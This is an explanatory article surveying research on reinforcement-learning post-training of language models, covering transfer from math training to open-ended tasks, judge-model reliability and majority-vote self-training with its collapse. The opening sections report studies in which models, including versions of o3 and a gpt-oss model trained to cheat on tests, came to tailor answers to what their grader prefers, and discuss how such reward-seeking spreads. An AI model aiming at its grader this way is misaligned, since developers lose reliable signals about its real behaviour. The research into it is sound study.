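The effect also appeared on questions with no moral content. For example, the model might be given documents in which users prefer for-loops and the grader prefers list comprehensions, two ways to build a list in Python. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model matched the grader's preference more often. When the documents instead described a disagreement between two parties that didn't include the grader, the results changed little during training. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive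 to graders in particular, not just more likely to treat documents as true.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. But Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in another model, gpt-oss-120b. After training that taught it to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

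### How a habit can spread without being rewarded

An answer check never looks at whether a model thinks about its grader, so it may seem odd that training could encourage the habit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this kind of effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. If each output has a fixed trait score $s$, and one training step multiplies its probability by $\omega$, the average trait level $T$ changes by

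$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose a model has ten equally likely outputs, of which five are correct and four mention what a grader would look for. Training multiplies the probability of each correct output by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8. If three of the four outputs with the trait are correct, their total probability rises from 40% to 3 × 12% + 1 × 8% = 44%. If only two are correct, it stays at 40%. The check rewards only correctness in both cases, but the trait becomes more common when it happens to correlate with correct answers.

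The toy experiments in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept the rewards the same while varying how the trait was connected to them. The reward curves were identical but the trait developed differently, so a developer who watches only the reward would miss the difference.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute favors strategies that work across many environments. A trick for factoring polynomials helps only with algebra, while working out what the grader rewards can help with math, code and essays. As the variety of tasks grows, the model practices each specialized trick less but can still practice the general strategy on every task. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same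 hypothesis, since reward-seeking can come to dominate in it even from a very rare start if training is diverse enough.

This result would be awkward for developers, because varied training is also a plausible way to make abilities carry over to new tasks. However, the blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method of Højmark and colleagues to Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the increase. This suggests that some models can go through RLVR without becoming noticeably more focused on their grader, though one course project on a different model doesn't refute the o3 results.

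## How far the gains carry over to open-ended tasks

Nobody seems to have tested *ACC-Collab* on tasks like the teacher's letter, but several groups have tested whether reinforcement learning on math problems improves a model's answers to open-ended requests. Comparing finished models doesn't show whether it does, because models trained with an answer check usually learn from different prompts than models trained with a reward model.

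### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, changed one of these at a time. (They are not the group that studied invented tools.) They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts per run, going through the prompts 15 times with PPO. The prompts came from three collections:

- competition problems from MATH;
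- questions on many subjects, mostly science and engineering, with known answers;
- chat requests without known answers, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

The reward came either from an answer check or from a reward model.

The evaluation of open-ended quality used two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (805 requests) and Arena-Hard (500 requests). For each request, a judge model compares the trained model's output with an older GPT-4 model's output and picks the better one. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the trained model wins, so 50 means the judge picks each model about equally often. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for output length. Arena-Hard runs each comparison twice, with the order of the outputs swapped.

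| | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Trained on math with an answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Trained on chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on math with known answers raised both open-ended scores a lot, although the training included no chat requests. But the gain soon levelled off. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.2 after five passes through the prompts, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen. More questions didn't help either. Other researchers trained General-Reasoner-4B with an answer check on about 230,000 questions from many subjects, 46 times as many prompts, and it scored almost the same, with 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

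The next table shows how the prompts and the reward each affected the open-ended scores. Each cell gives AlpacaEval 2 and then Arena-Hard.

| Prompts | Answer check | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 29.9 / 64.2 | 34.3 / 65.8 |
| Many subjects | 35.1 / 65.9 | 47.8 / 73.7 |
| Chat | – | 61.2 / 79.4 |

On math prompts, replacing the answer check with the reward model made little difference. Competition problems can be answered well in only a few ways, so the reward model had little to reward besides a sound solution. On the mixed questions, where explanations can vary more, the same change added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. With the reward model, moving from math to chat prompts added 26.9 points.

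The experiment has no result for chat prompts without a reward model, because an answer check can't grade chat requests. It does show that a reward model helps much less without chat prompts.

### Gains from a weak starting point

The rise from 4.3 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2 probably overstates how much math training improves conversation. Qwen3-4B-Base had only been pretrained, and 25.6% of its Arena-Hard outputs ran on to the 4,096-token limit. After math training, only 3.2% did. Almost any training that teaches a model to answer and then stop should help it win more comparisons.

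A model that already follows instructions is a better test. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one such model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and with a larger pretrained Qwen model. Each table cell lists the scores on MATH-500, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in that order.

| | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 / 14.2 / 45.6 | 43.6 / 20.8 / 26.0 |
| Math with an answer check | 82.4 / 35.6 / 69.0 | 46.8 / 23.3 / 27.2 |
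| Chat with a reward model | 81.0 / 63.6 / 85.1 | 47.2 / 35.1 / 45.9 |

The 8-billion-parameter model behaved like the smaller Qwen. The Llama model gained only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 on Arena-Hard from math training. Its math score also rose by only 3.2 points, so there was less improvement to carry over.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found no carry-over in a similar case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, then trained it on math problems, checking its answers. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 18.8% to 24.7%, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 29.7 to 28.5. Its score on WildBench, a set of real user requests scored from −100 to 100, fell from −1.6 to −1.8. Training the same model on chat prompts with a reward model raised its AlpacaEval 2 score to 52.3 and its WildBench score to 38.1.

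By contrast, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain for the pretrained model Qwen2.5-3B. Math training raised its average on five open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 22.6. Training on open-ended prompts, with rewards for matching the key words and style of good reference outputs, raised it to 31.1.

Math training helped the three pretrained models and did little for the two that had already learned to follow instructions. This may be because math training mostly teaches a pretrained model to respond properly. The difference could also come from the model family, since all three pretrained models were Qwen models and the other two were Llama models. Shao and colleagues' random-reward experiments had already shown that the two families can respond very differently to the same training.

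### Better math without known answers

The more surprising result in the first table is that the model scored 79.2% on MATH-500 after chat training, which used no known answers. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Format alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the share of problems the model got wrong through faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness. This is plausible, because people comparing two answers to a factual question often prefer the right one.

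Training with an answer check still did better on some tasks. On the AIME, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.3% after math training with a check and 11.7% after chat training. On a set of short programming problems, the scores were 61.1% and 56.4%, respectively.

There is also a less interesting explanation, which is that some Qwen models get better at math after almost any reinforcement learning. None of the runs by Yin and colleagues used random rewards, but Jiang and colleagues included one. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on open-ended prompts and compared random rewards with those of a reward model:

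| | MATH | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0 | 9.6 |
| Random rewards | 59.7 | 11.0 |
| Reward model | 59.6 | 28.8 |

Random rewards produced all of the math gain but almost none of the open-ended gain. Neither kind of reward improved the 7-billion-parameter version's MATH score. These models are older than the ones Yin and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't refute their finding, but it is a good reason to run the same control on Qwen3.

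In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments with Llama, chat training raised MATH-500 accuracy from 13.0% to 18.8% in the version that answered directly, not far below the 21.5% reached with math training. In the version that reasoned first, chat training raised accuracy only from 18.8% to 19.4%, while math training raised it to 24.7%. A reward model can replace known answers for some math training, but apparently not reliably.

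### Combining the two kinds of training

Developers can use both kinds of prompt, either mixed together or one after the other. Yin and colleagues tried several combinations with the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half math, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half math, half chat, answer check for the math | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
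| Math with an answer check, then chat with a reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with a reward model, then math with an answer check | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

The last two runs had twice as much training as the first two, so their higher scores aren't strictly comparable. When Yin and colleagues repeated the first run with a different random seed, its MATH-500 score changed by 2.0 points and its AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.5. The 2.4-point gain on MATH-500 from using the answer check in a mixed run could therefore be chance, but the 7.5-point loss on AlpacaEval 2 is less likely to be.

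The order of training also mattered. Adding math training after chat training lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2 but didn't lower the Arena-Hard score. It is not clear why the results differed, since the two benchmarks supposedly measure similar things.

Other experiments support mixing math and open-ended prompts. Jiang and colleagues replaced half of 10,000 math problems with open-ended prompts. The math average stayed at 51.9, and the open-ended average rose from 22.6 to 30.7. Bhaskar and colleagues' even mixture of math and chat data reached 24.0% on MATH-500, close to the result of math training alone, but scored 13 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 than chat training alone.

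### Whether the judge shares the reward model's tastes

All of these open-ended scores depend on judge models. If the judge and the reward model give higher scores to the same superficial features, training with the reward model will raise the judge's score without making the answers more useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that both tend to give higher scores to long outputs. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that much of the measured gain from preference training comes from longer responses.

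Length doesn't explain the gap between the two models' scores, although the chat-trained model wrote more. Its typical AlpacaEval answer had 729 tokens, compared with about 440 for the model trained with an answer check. AlpacaEval 2 already corrects for length. When Yin and colleagues also corrected the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still led 77.0 to 62.8.

These corrections can't remove subtler habits. Bhaskar and colleagues found that after reward-model training, their reasoning model ended with a line inviting the user to continue the conversation 23 percentage points more often, and praised its own answer 22 points more often. In another test, they gave outputs a bonus for containing the word "absolutely", and within 100 training steps the word appeared in 96% of them. A reward model with a less obvious quirk could teach a model an equally useless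 habit.

As a partial check on their Qwen2-72B-Instruct scores, Yin and colleagues rescored three of their models with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chat training still came first, but its lead over math training shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Against the older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model scored 79.4 with Qwen as the judge and 40.5 with Gemini, so it beat GPT-4 under one judge and lost under the other. The ranking of the training methods therefore seems fairly reliable, but the sizes of the gaps seem to depend on the judge.

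Favoritism towards the judge's own model family is probably not the problem. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a Qwen judge was slightly harder on Qwen outputs than other judges were. The models that Yin and colleagues rescored were also all versions of the same Qwen model, so any favoritism should have helped them all.

How well judge models agree with people depends on the task:

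- On chat, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites a result of over 80% agreement for GPT-4, about the same as between two people.
- On research proposals, agreement was 72% for originality and 77% for likely impact in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026).
- On AI-written research reports, a judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026). The experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time.
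- On legal judgments, the correlation between a judge model's scores and those of legal experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.77 in *AppellateGen* (2026), depending on the quality they were scoring.

Judge models do much worse on fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares human readers' ratings with a judge model's on 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. The readers found the two groups about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge model gave every AI story a 5 for creativity. On the human stories, its rankings correlated only weakly with the readers', at 0.31 for level of detail and 0.01 for surprise.

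A judge that gives every AI story full marks can't show which of two training methods produces better stories. This result means that agreement on ordinary chat doesn't guarantee agreement on creative writing. It doesn't discredit the other scores, because judges usually do better when they compare two outputs directly, as on AlpacaEval 2.

People could make the comparison instead, but neither Yin and colleagues nor Bhaskar and colleagues asked anyone to compare a model trained on known answers with one trained on chat. Bhaskar and colleagues did run a blind test of two chat-trained models, and the one that reasoned before answering won 62% of comparisons on 50 prompts. With so few prompts, the standard error is about seven points, so the result could be due to chance.

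### Writing, research and long reasoning

Training on known answers has had its greatest success in models that reason at length before answering, which Yin and colleagues' models did not do. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without such reasoning on math and writing. Reasoning raised the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME math exam from 24.6% to 73.9%, but raised its score on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, only from 78.2 to 79.1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.0 on WritingBench, and DeepSeek-V3.1 without long reasoning scored 78.8.

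Liu and colleagues looked at the chains of reasoning to find out why. On math problems, the models often checked an answer or went back to try another approach, which helped them reach correct answers. On writing tasks, they mostly planned and then wrote, and rarely went back to look for faults in the draft. If RLVR had taught a general habit of careful revision, the models should have revised their writing too.

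Reasoning can still help with open-ended tasks if the training includes them. Liu and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to criticize and revise its drafts, using a judge model and rubrics, and its WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat with a reward model, and it averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks when trained with reasoning and 35.8 when trained without it.

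Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, are more optimistic about training on math alone. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on math problems with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and tested it on four benchmarks they classed as non-reasoning. The model's average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. Fine-tuning the same model on another model's correct solutions lowered the average to 29.0% or less, so reinforcement learning at least preserved other abilities much better.

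To compare models, they calculated how much of the gain in math carried over:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the average relative gain on a group of benchmarks, so a rise from 10% to 15% counts as 0.5. The model trained with reinforcement learning had a $\Delta R$ of 0.516 on the non-reasoning tasks and 1.759 on math, which gives a transfer index of 29.3%.

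That figure depends heavily on one benchmark. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 1.82. This accounts for 88% of the total gain on the four non-reasoning tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding commas, accuracy rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%. More importantly, all four benchmarks measure accuracy, so their answers can be checked. The study shows that math training can carry over to other questions with known answers, but it provides little evidence about whether it helps with open-ended tasks such as giving advice.

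Research planning is closer to advice, because many plans can be good. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an AI agent to design benchmarks for testing other AI research agents. Without human direction, it produced a benchmark that was far too easy to be useful, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98.0 out of 100. When a researcher supplied detailed instructions and source material, Claude's score fell to 65.9 on one benchmark and 84.4 on another. One sentence of direction helped less. The study didn't compare ways of training the agent, and the unaided result comes from one run. But it suggests that an agent able to write and run all the necessary code may still need help deciding what is worth measuring.

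### Debates on questions without a correct answer

*ACC-Collab* scores a remark by how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer. On an opinion question, a researcher can only measure whether a remark changes anyone's position. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) measured this on 50 survey questions about political and social issues, each with fixed answer options. Two or three models chose an option independently and then replied to one another's arguments. For each reply, Qian prompted the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

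The tone of the instructions strongly affected what the models wrote. With friendly instructions, they declared strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the combination of models, and with hostile instructions in only 10% to 19%. A separate model that judged the replies mostly confirmed these labels. But the debates hardly changed the models' choices, which were the same at the end as at the start in 92% to 97% of cases.

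This would make labels like *ACC-Collab*'s hard to produce, even with a substitute for the correct answer. When almost every debate ends where it began, most remarks have about the same effect on the outcome, so few would form a preference pair. The result also shows that a critic can become more argumentative without becoming more influential, so the stronger objections of *ACC-Collab*'s trained critics wouldn't by themselves be evidence of better discussion.

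The comparison is limited because Qian's models had no special training for debate, and because a model can keep its choice while giving better reasons for it. In one test, Qwen3.8-27B kept its choice after an objection but endorsed its earlier reasoning less strongly. Qian also didn't evaluate the quality of the answers, and on these questions a change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement.

### What benchmarks with known answers can't test

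Even a broad set of questions with known answers may not reveal whether a model gives good advice. In the first experiment, the math-trained and chat-trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base scored within 0.6 points of each other on MATH-500, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores differed by 31.3 points with one judge and 13.0 with the other. Testing on more math problems would have measured the same ability more precisely without revealing this difference.

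A reply to the teacher's letter might be good because it asks about the facts she left out, whichever plan it recommends. A benchmark with a known answer has to count one plan as correct, so it would give full marks to careless advice that recommended the same plan.

The open-ended benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard score a single reply, but someone asking for financial advice could get better advice after answering a question about their savings. The benchmarks also measure which reply a judge prefers, not whether the advice helped. Nobody seems to have tested whether training on known answers improves advice over a longer conversation, or whether people who follow that advice are better off.

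A fairer test would start with several models, from more than one family, that already follow instructions. Researchers would train one copy of each on known answers and another with random rewards, then ask experienced career advisers to compare their replies to letters like hers without knowing which copy wrote each reply. This would separate the effect of known answers from that of training in general, and it wouldn't depend on a judge model's preferences. It still wouldn't show the long-term results of the advice.

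## Replacing the answer key with the model's own majority vote

When a question has no stored answer, a developer can sample many outputs and treat the most common final answer as correct. This majority-vote label takes almost no extra compute, because reinforcement learning samples many outputs anyway. It works when correct solutions agree with each other more than wrong ones do. Suppose a model attempts the problem about Natalia's clips ten times, answering 72 four times, 24 three times, and three other numbers once each. The label is 72, which is correct, although most of the outputs were wrong.

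### The vote as a reward or a preference label

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards the model when its output matches its own most common answer, instead of a stored one. The rest of the training is ordinary reinforcement learning. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on three math benchmarks from 35.3% to 65.0%. A version trained on known answers reached 62.0%, but it had not trained on the test questions, so the comparison favors TTRL.

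Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO) turns the vote into preference labels. It labels an output with the most common answer as preferred and an output with a less common answer as rejected, then trains the model on these pairs with a version of DPO. The two answers in a pair always differ, so at most one is correct. If the majority answer is wrong, the pair either ranks a wrong output above a correct one or compares two wrong outputs.

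Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the vote as a reward on ordinary training questions, with 32 outputs per question. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH or on old AIME problems and tested it on other competition problems. Accuracy rose about as much as with known answers. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a poor test of any reward, since even random rewards improve it a lot. Wilson and colleagues provide better evidence from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By their approximate figures, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 52.7% to 58.5% with votes and to 59.0% with known answers.

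### Voting after a discussion

The vote can also come at the end of a discussion, as it did in *Multiagent Finetuning*. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presents Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), in which three copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the other two solutions and answers again. The most common answer in this second round becomes the label. Solutions that reach it are preferred, and the others are rejected. Unlike *ACC-Collab*, MACA has no critic and uses no known answers. The training prompts include the other copies' solutions, so the model also practices learning from them.

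The researchers trained four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 1,500 questions from each dataset. They also trained the same models with known-answer labels. The table gives the accuracy of a single output before training, after DPO with vote labels, and after DPO with known-answer labels, in that order.

| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 7.7 / 23.0 / 17.1 | 23.0 / 44.2 / 46.5 |
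| Llama-3B | 27.9 / 40.7 / 38.4 | 57.3 / 66.7 / 56.9 |
| Phi-4B | 34.6 / 36.3 / 37.0 | 67.3 / 76.6 / 75.8 |
| Llama-8B | 22.9 / 46.4 / 45.1 | 57.9 / 77.7 / 76.3 |

Vote labels did better than known answers in six of eight cases with DPO, but known answers did better in six of eight with GRPO. A vote can't be more accurate than a correct answer key, so something other than label accuracy must explain its wins with DPO. One possibility is that voting still produces preference pairs from three different wrong answers, while the known answer produces none. Some known-answer runs also went badly. With KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need pairs, training on known answers lowered Llama-3B's GSM8K score from 57.3% to 27.3%. The two kinds of label performed similarly overall, and these results aren't good evidence that votes are better.

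Discussions improved too. On MATH, the final vote of three Llama-8B copies was correct 32.8% of the time before training and 59.7% afterwards. Part of the improvement came from shorter solutions, because the researchers limited each output to 256 tokens and the untrained models often ran out before answering. But the gains persisted when they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens.

To find out whether the discussion was necessary, Samanta and colleagues also trained the models on votes among independent answers. Llama-8B gained 3.7 points on MATH when trained this way with DPO, without ScPO's weighting of the pairs, compared with 17.1 for MACA. When trained with GRPO, as in TTRL, it gained 7.5 points on MATH but lost 13.5 on GSM8K. MACA had the largest gain in six of eight comparisons, and both exceptions were for Qwen-2B.

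Even after discussion, the majority answer can be wrong. In one example, the copies had to work out how far Sophia can drive on a full 12-gallon tank if her car used 4 gallons of gas over 100 miles. Two untrained copies answered 48 miles and the third correctly answered 300, so 48 became the label and the only correct solution was marked as rejected. After training, all three copies answered 300. The labels are informative, but many are wrong. In a sample of 742 problems, 68.0% of the solutions on the majority side were correct, compared with 28.1% on the minority side.

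### How a wrong majority becomes unanimous

If six of ten attempts at the clips problem give 24, the majority-vote label is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to answer 24, so 24 is even more likely to win the next vote.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how fast this happens. They use the exact solution that underlies DPO, with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else. If the majority answer has probability $p$, one full round of training changes it to

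$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With β = 1, the probability of answering 24 rises from 60% to 80%, then to 92% and 97%. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but He et al. prove that the probability still approaches 100% if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. They call this sharpening. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so sharpening also makes a model reliably wrong on questions where its majority answer is wrong.

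Taking more samples helps only when the model's most frequent answer is right. Consider a question with two possible answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 samples and 98% with 101. If the model is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of error. A small sample can miss the answer that the model gives most often, and more samples fix this. But if the model's most frequent answer is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely to become the label.

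Such false majorities are more common on hard questions. Wilson and colleagues drew 64 outputs per question from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the majority was wrong on about 25% of MATH-500. It was wrong on 66 of the 134 problems at the highest difficulty level (49%), compared with about 16% of the easier problems. This is a problem because known answers are also hardest to obtain for hard questions.

### Training that improves and then collapses

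When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems, majority votes at first worked as well as known answers, or slightly better. Later, the model's outputs increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell. Nearly every setting the researchers tried for temperature, batch size, penalties and number of samples eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Training collapsed sooner with larger votes. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 outputs per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for one full pass through the dataset.

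Shafayat and colleagues saw the same pattern on a similar set of problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply, while training with known answers kept improving the model. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This earns the full voting reward, because a model that always answers 1 always matches its own majority vote.

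In the most extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME. The model started with 0.8% accuracy, so almost all its majority-vote labels were wrong. During training, the average share of outputs that agreed with the majority approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 0.3%, also collapsed on these questions. Three larger or more specialized Qwen models started between 2.4% and 8.0%, and all three improved with TTRL. A very low starting accuracy is a bad sign, but TTRL can also hurt a model that starts higher. It lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on the math part of MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 10.9%.

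Wang and colleagues developed a variant of DPO that makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the other methods without known answers in 24 of 30 tests, but it collapsed on the 2025 AIME with the two weakest models. Their analysis predicts this collapse, since the method can't distinguish a wrong answer that wins the vote easily from a correct one.

He and colleagues trained seven models on their own majority votes and recorded how long each one lasted before collapsing. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on known answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training runs, so it could help a developer choose a starting model.

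### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Training on a model's majority votes can turn a false majority into a correct one, which suggests that wrong labels do more than reinforce wrong answers. After Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with votes for 20 steps on other problems, 13 of the 66 false majorities on the hardest MATH-500 problems (20%) had become correct, compared with about 7% from resampling alone. Only three of the 68 correct majorities became wrong.

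Their explanation is that a model learns from many questions at once. Each training step adds up the parameter changes suggested by every question in a batch and applies the total. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the label for Sophia's car is wrong, the other questions can still teach the model to divide miles by gallons.

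The effect of the errors depends on whether they cancel, as raters' random mistakes tend to, or add up, as a judge's consistent bias toward long outputs does.

To make this precise, let $G$ be the total update from known answers. The update from votes is

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\lambda)\,G + E$$

where $E$ is at right angles to $G$. The number λ measures shrinkage, which makes the step in the right direction smaller. Only $E$ changes the direction. Misdirection, $R$, is the length of $E$ divided by the length of $G$. For a batch of $B$ questions, of which a share ε have a false majority,

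$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ is the typical size of the error from one wrongly labeled question, and $s_g$ is the typical size of one question's update from its known answer. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how far the errors from different questions point the same way. A value of 0 means they have no common direction, and 1 means they are identical. The alignment $\rho_g$ is the same measure for the updates from known answers. Misdirection is large when many labels are wrong, when each error is large, and when the errors line up with each other more than the correct updates do.

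The next table shows the misdirection when 30% of majorities are false, $s_e$ equals $s_g$, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02.

| Questions in the batch | Errors share no direction ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors as aligned as the correct updates ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

If the errors share no common direction across questions, a larger batch removes almost all the misdirection, however many labels are wrong. Even a small common direction leaves some misdirection at any batch size. Over hundreds of questions, an alignment as small as 0.02 outweighs everything specific to a single question.

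### Measuring the direction of the updates

Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the updates from known answers had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority was correct and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors from voting had an alignment below 0.001, about the same as random rewards.

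They then compared the directions of whole updates using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Updates from different questions differ in direction even when both use known answers. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two such updates had a cosine of 0.606, while a vote update and a known-answer update had a cosine of 0.600. After correcting for the noise from using a limited number of questions, they found that the cosine between vote and known-answer updates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013 across all five models. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.) All five results were within error of 1, so on average, votes and known answers pushed the model in the same direction.

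These comparisons used only questions with both correct and wrong outputs, which were 164 of the 256 in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch. On the other questions, known answers provide no signal, but votes often do. Including those questions left the corrected cosine within error of 1, at 0.985, but raised the misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75. Real training with votes is therefore noisier than the main figures suggest.

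A second experiment tested the explanation directly. The researchers took the known-answer marks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reversed some of them, either at random or by a shared rule. The rule reversed the marks of the longest correct outputs and the shortest wrong ones, which encourages short outputs on every question. The table gives the corrected cosine with the original update.

| Share of marks reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
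|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random reversals didn't change the update's direction, which fits the earlier finding that random errors mostly slow learning. With the shared rule, the same number of mistakes turned the update slightly away from the correct direction. This is strong evidence that a label's error rate is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The same concern applies to reward models, which score certain kinds of output higher on every question. The reward model in this test had a corrected cosine of 0.982, slightly but measurably below 1.

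Votes also have to come from the current model. After 20 steps, votes from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as the current model's, with 33% of majorities correct compared with 35%, but they gave only 63% of the known-answer update, compared with 98%. This could be a disadvantage for methods that make all their preference pairs in advance.

### Why a good direction doesn't prevent collapse

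Even in this experiment, known answers produced the better model. After 20 steps, single-output accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with known answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 outputs rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with known answers. Voting therefore gave about 90% of the single-output gain from known answers, but only about a quarter of the majority gain. The model trained on votes mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more often, as the sharpening argument predicts.

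The cosine describes only one step of a collapse that develops over many. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors from nine successive checkpoints and found that they leaned slightly in a common direction. The average cosine between errors from different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for known-answer updates. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have with unrelated errors, which could become important over hundreds of steps.

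Their run was also short, at 26 steps of 256 questions, or about 6,700 questions counting repeats. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, so their peak at 400 to 600 steps came after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differed, but the shorter run may have ended before a collapse could begin.

The misdirection formula can explain a collapse if the errors become more aligned during training. At first, the wrong answers to Natalia's and Sophia's problems have little in common. Once a model starts to give the same answer to everything, the vote rewards that answer on every question, so the errors share a direction and no longer cancel. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by measuring the alignment during a collapse.

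The 2025 AIME run had other disadvantages. Its batches had 24 questions, fewer than the 37 to 66 at which the common part of the known-answer updates began to dominate in three of Wilson and colleagues' models. The model was almost never right, so it had little correct signal to outweigh its errors. It also saw the same 30 questions up to 240 times, so the same mistakes recurred instead of being averaged with new ones.

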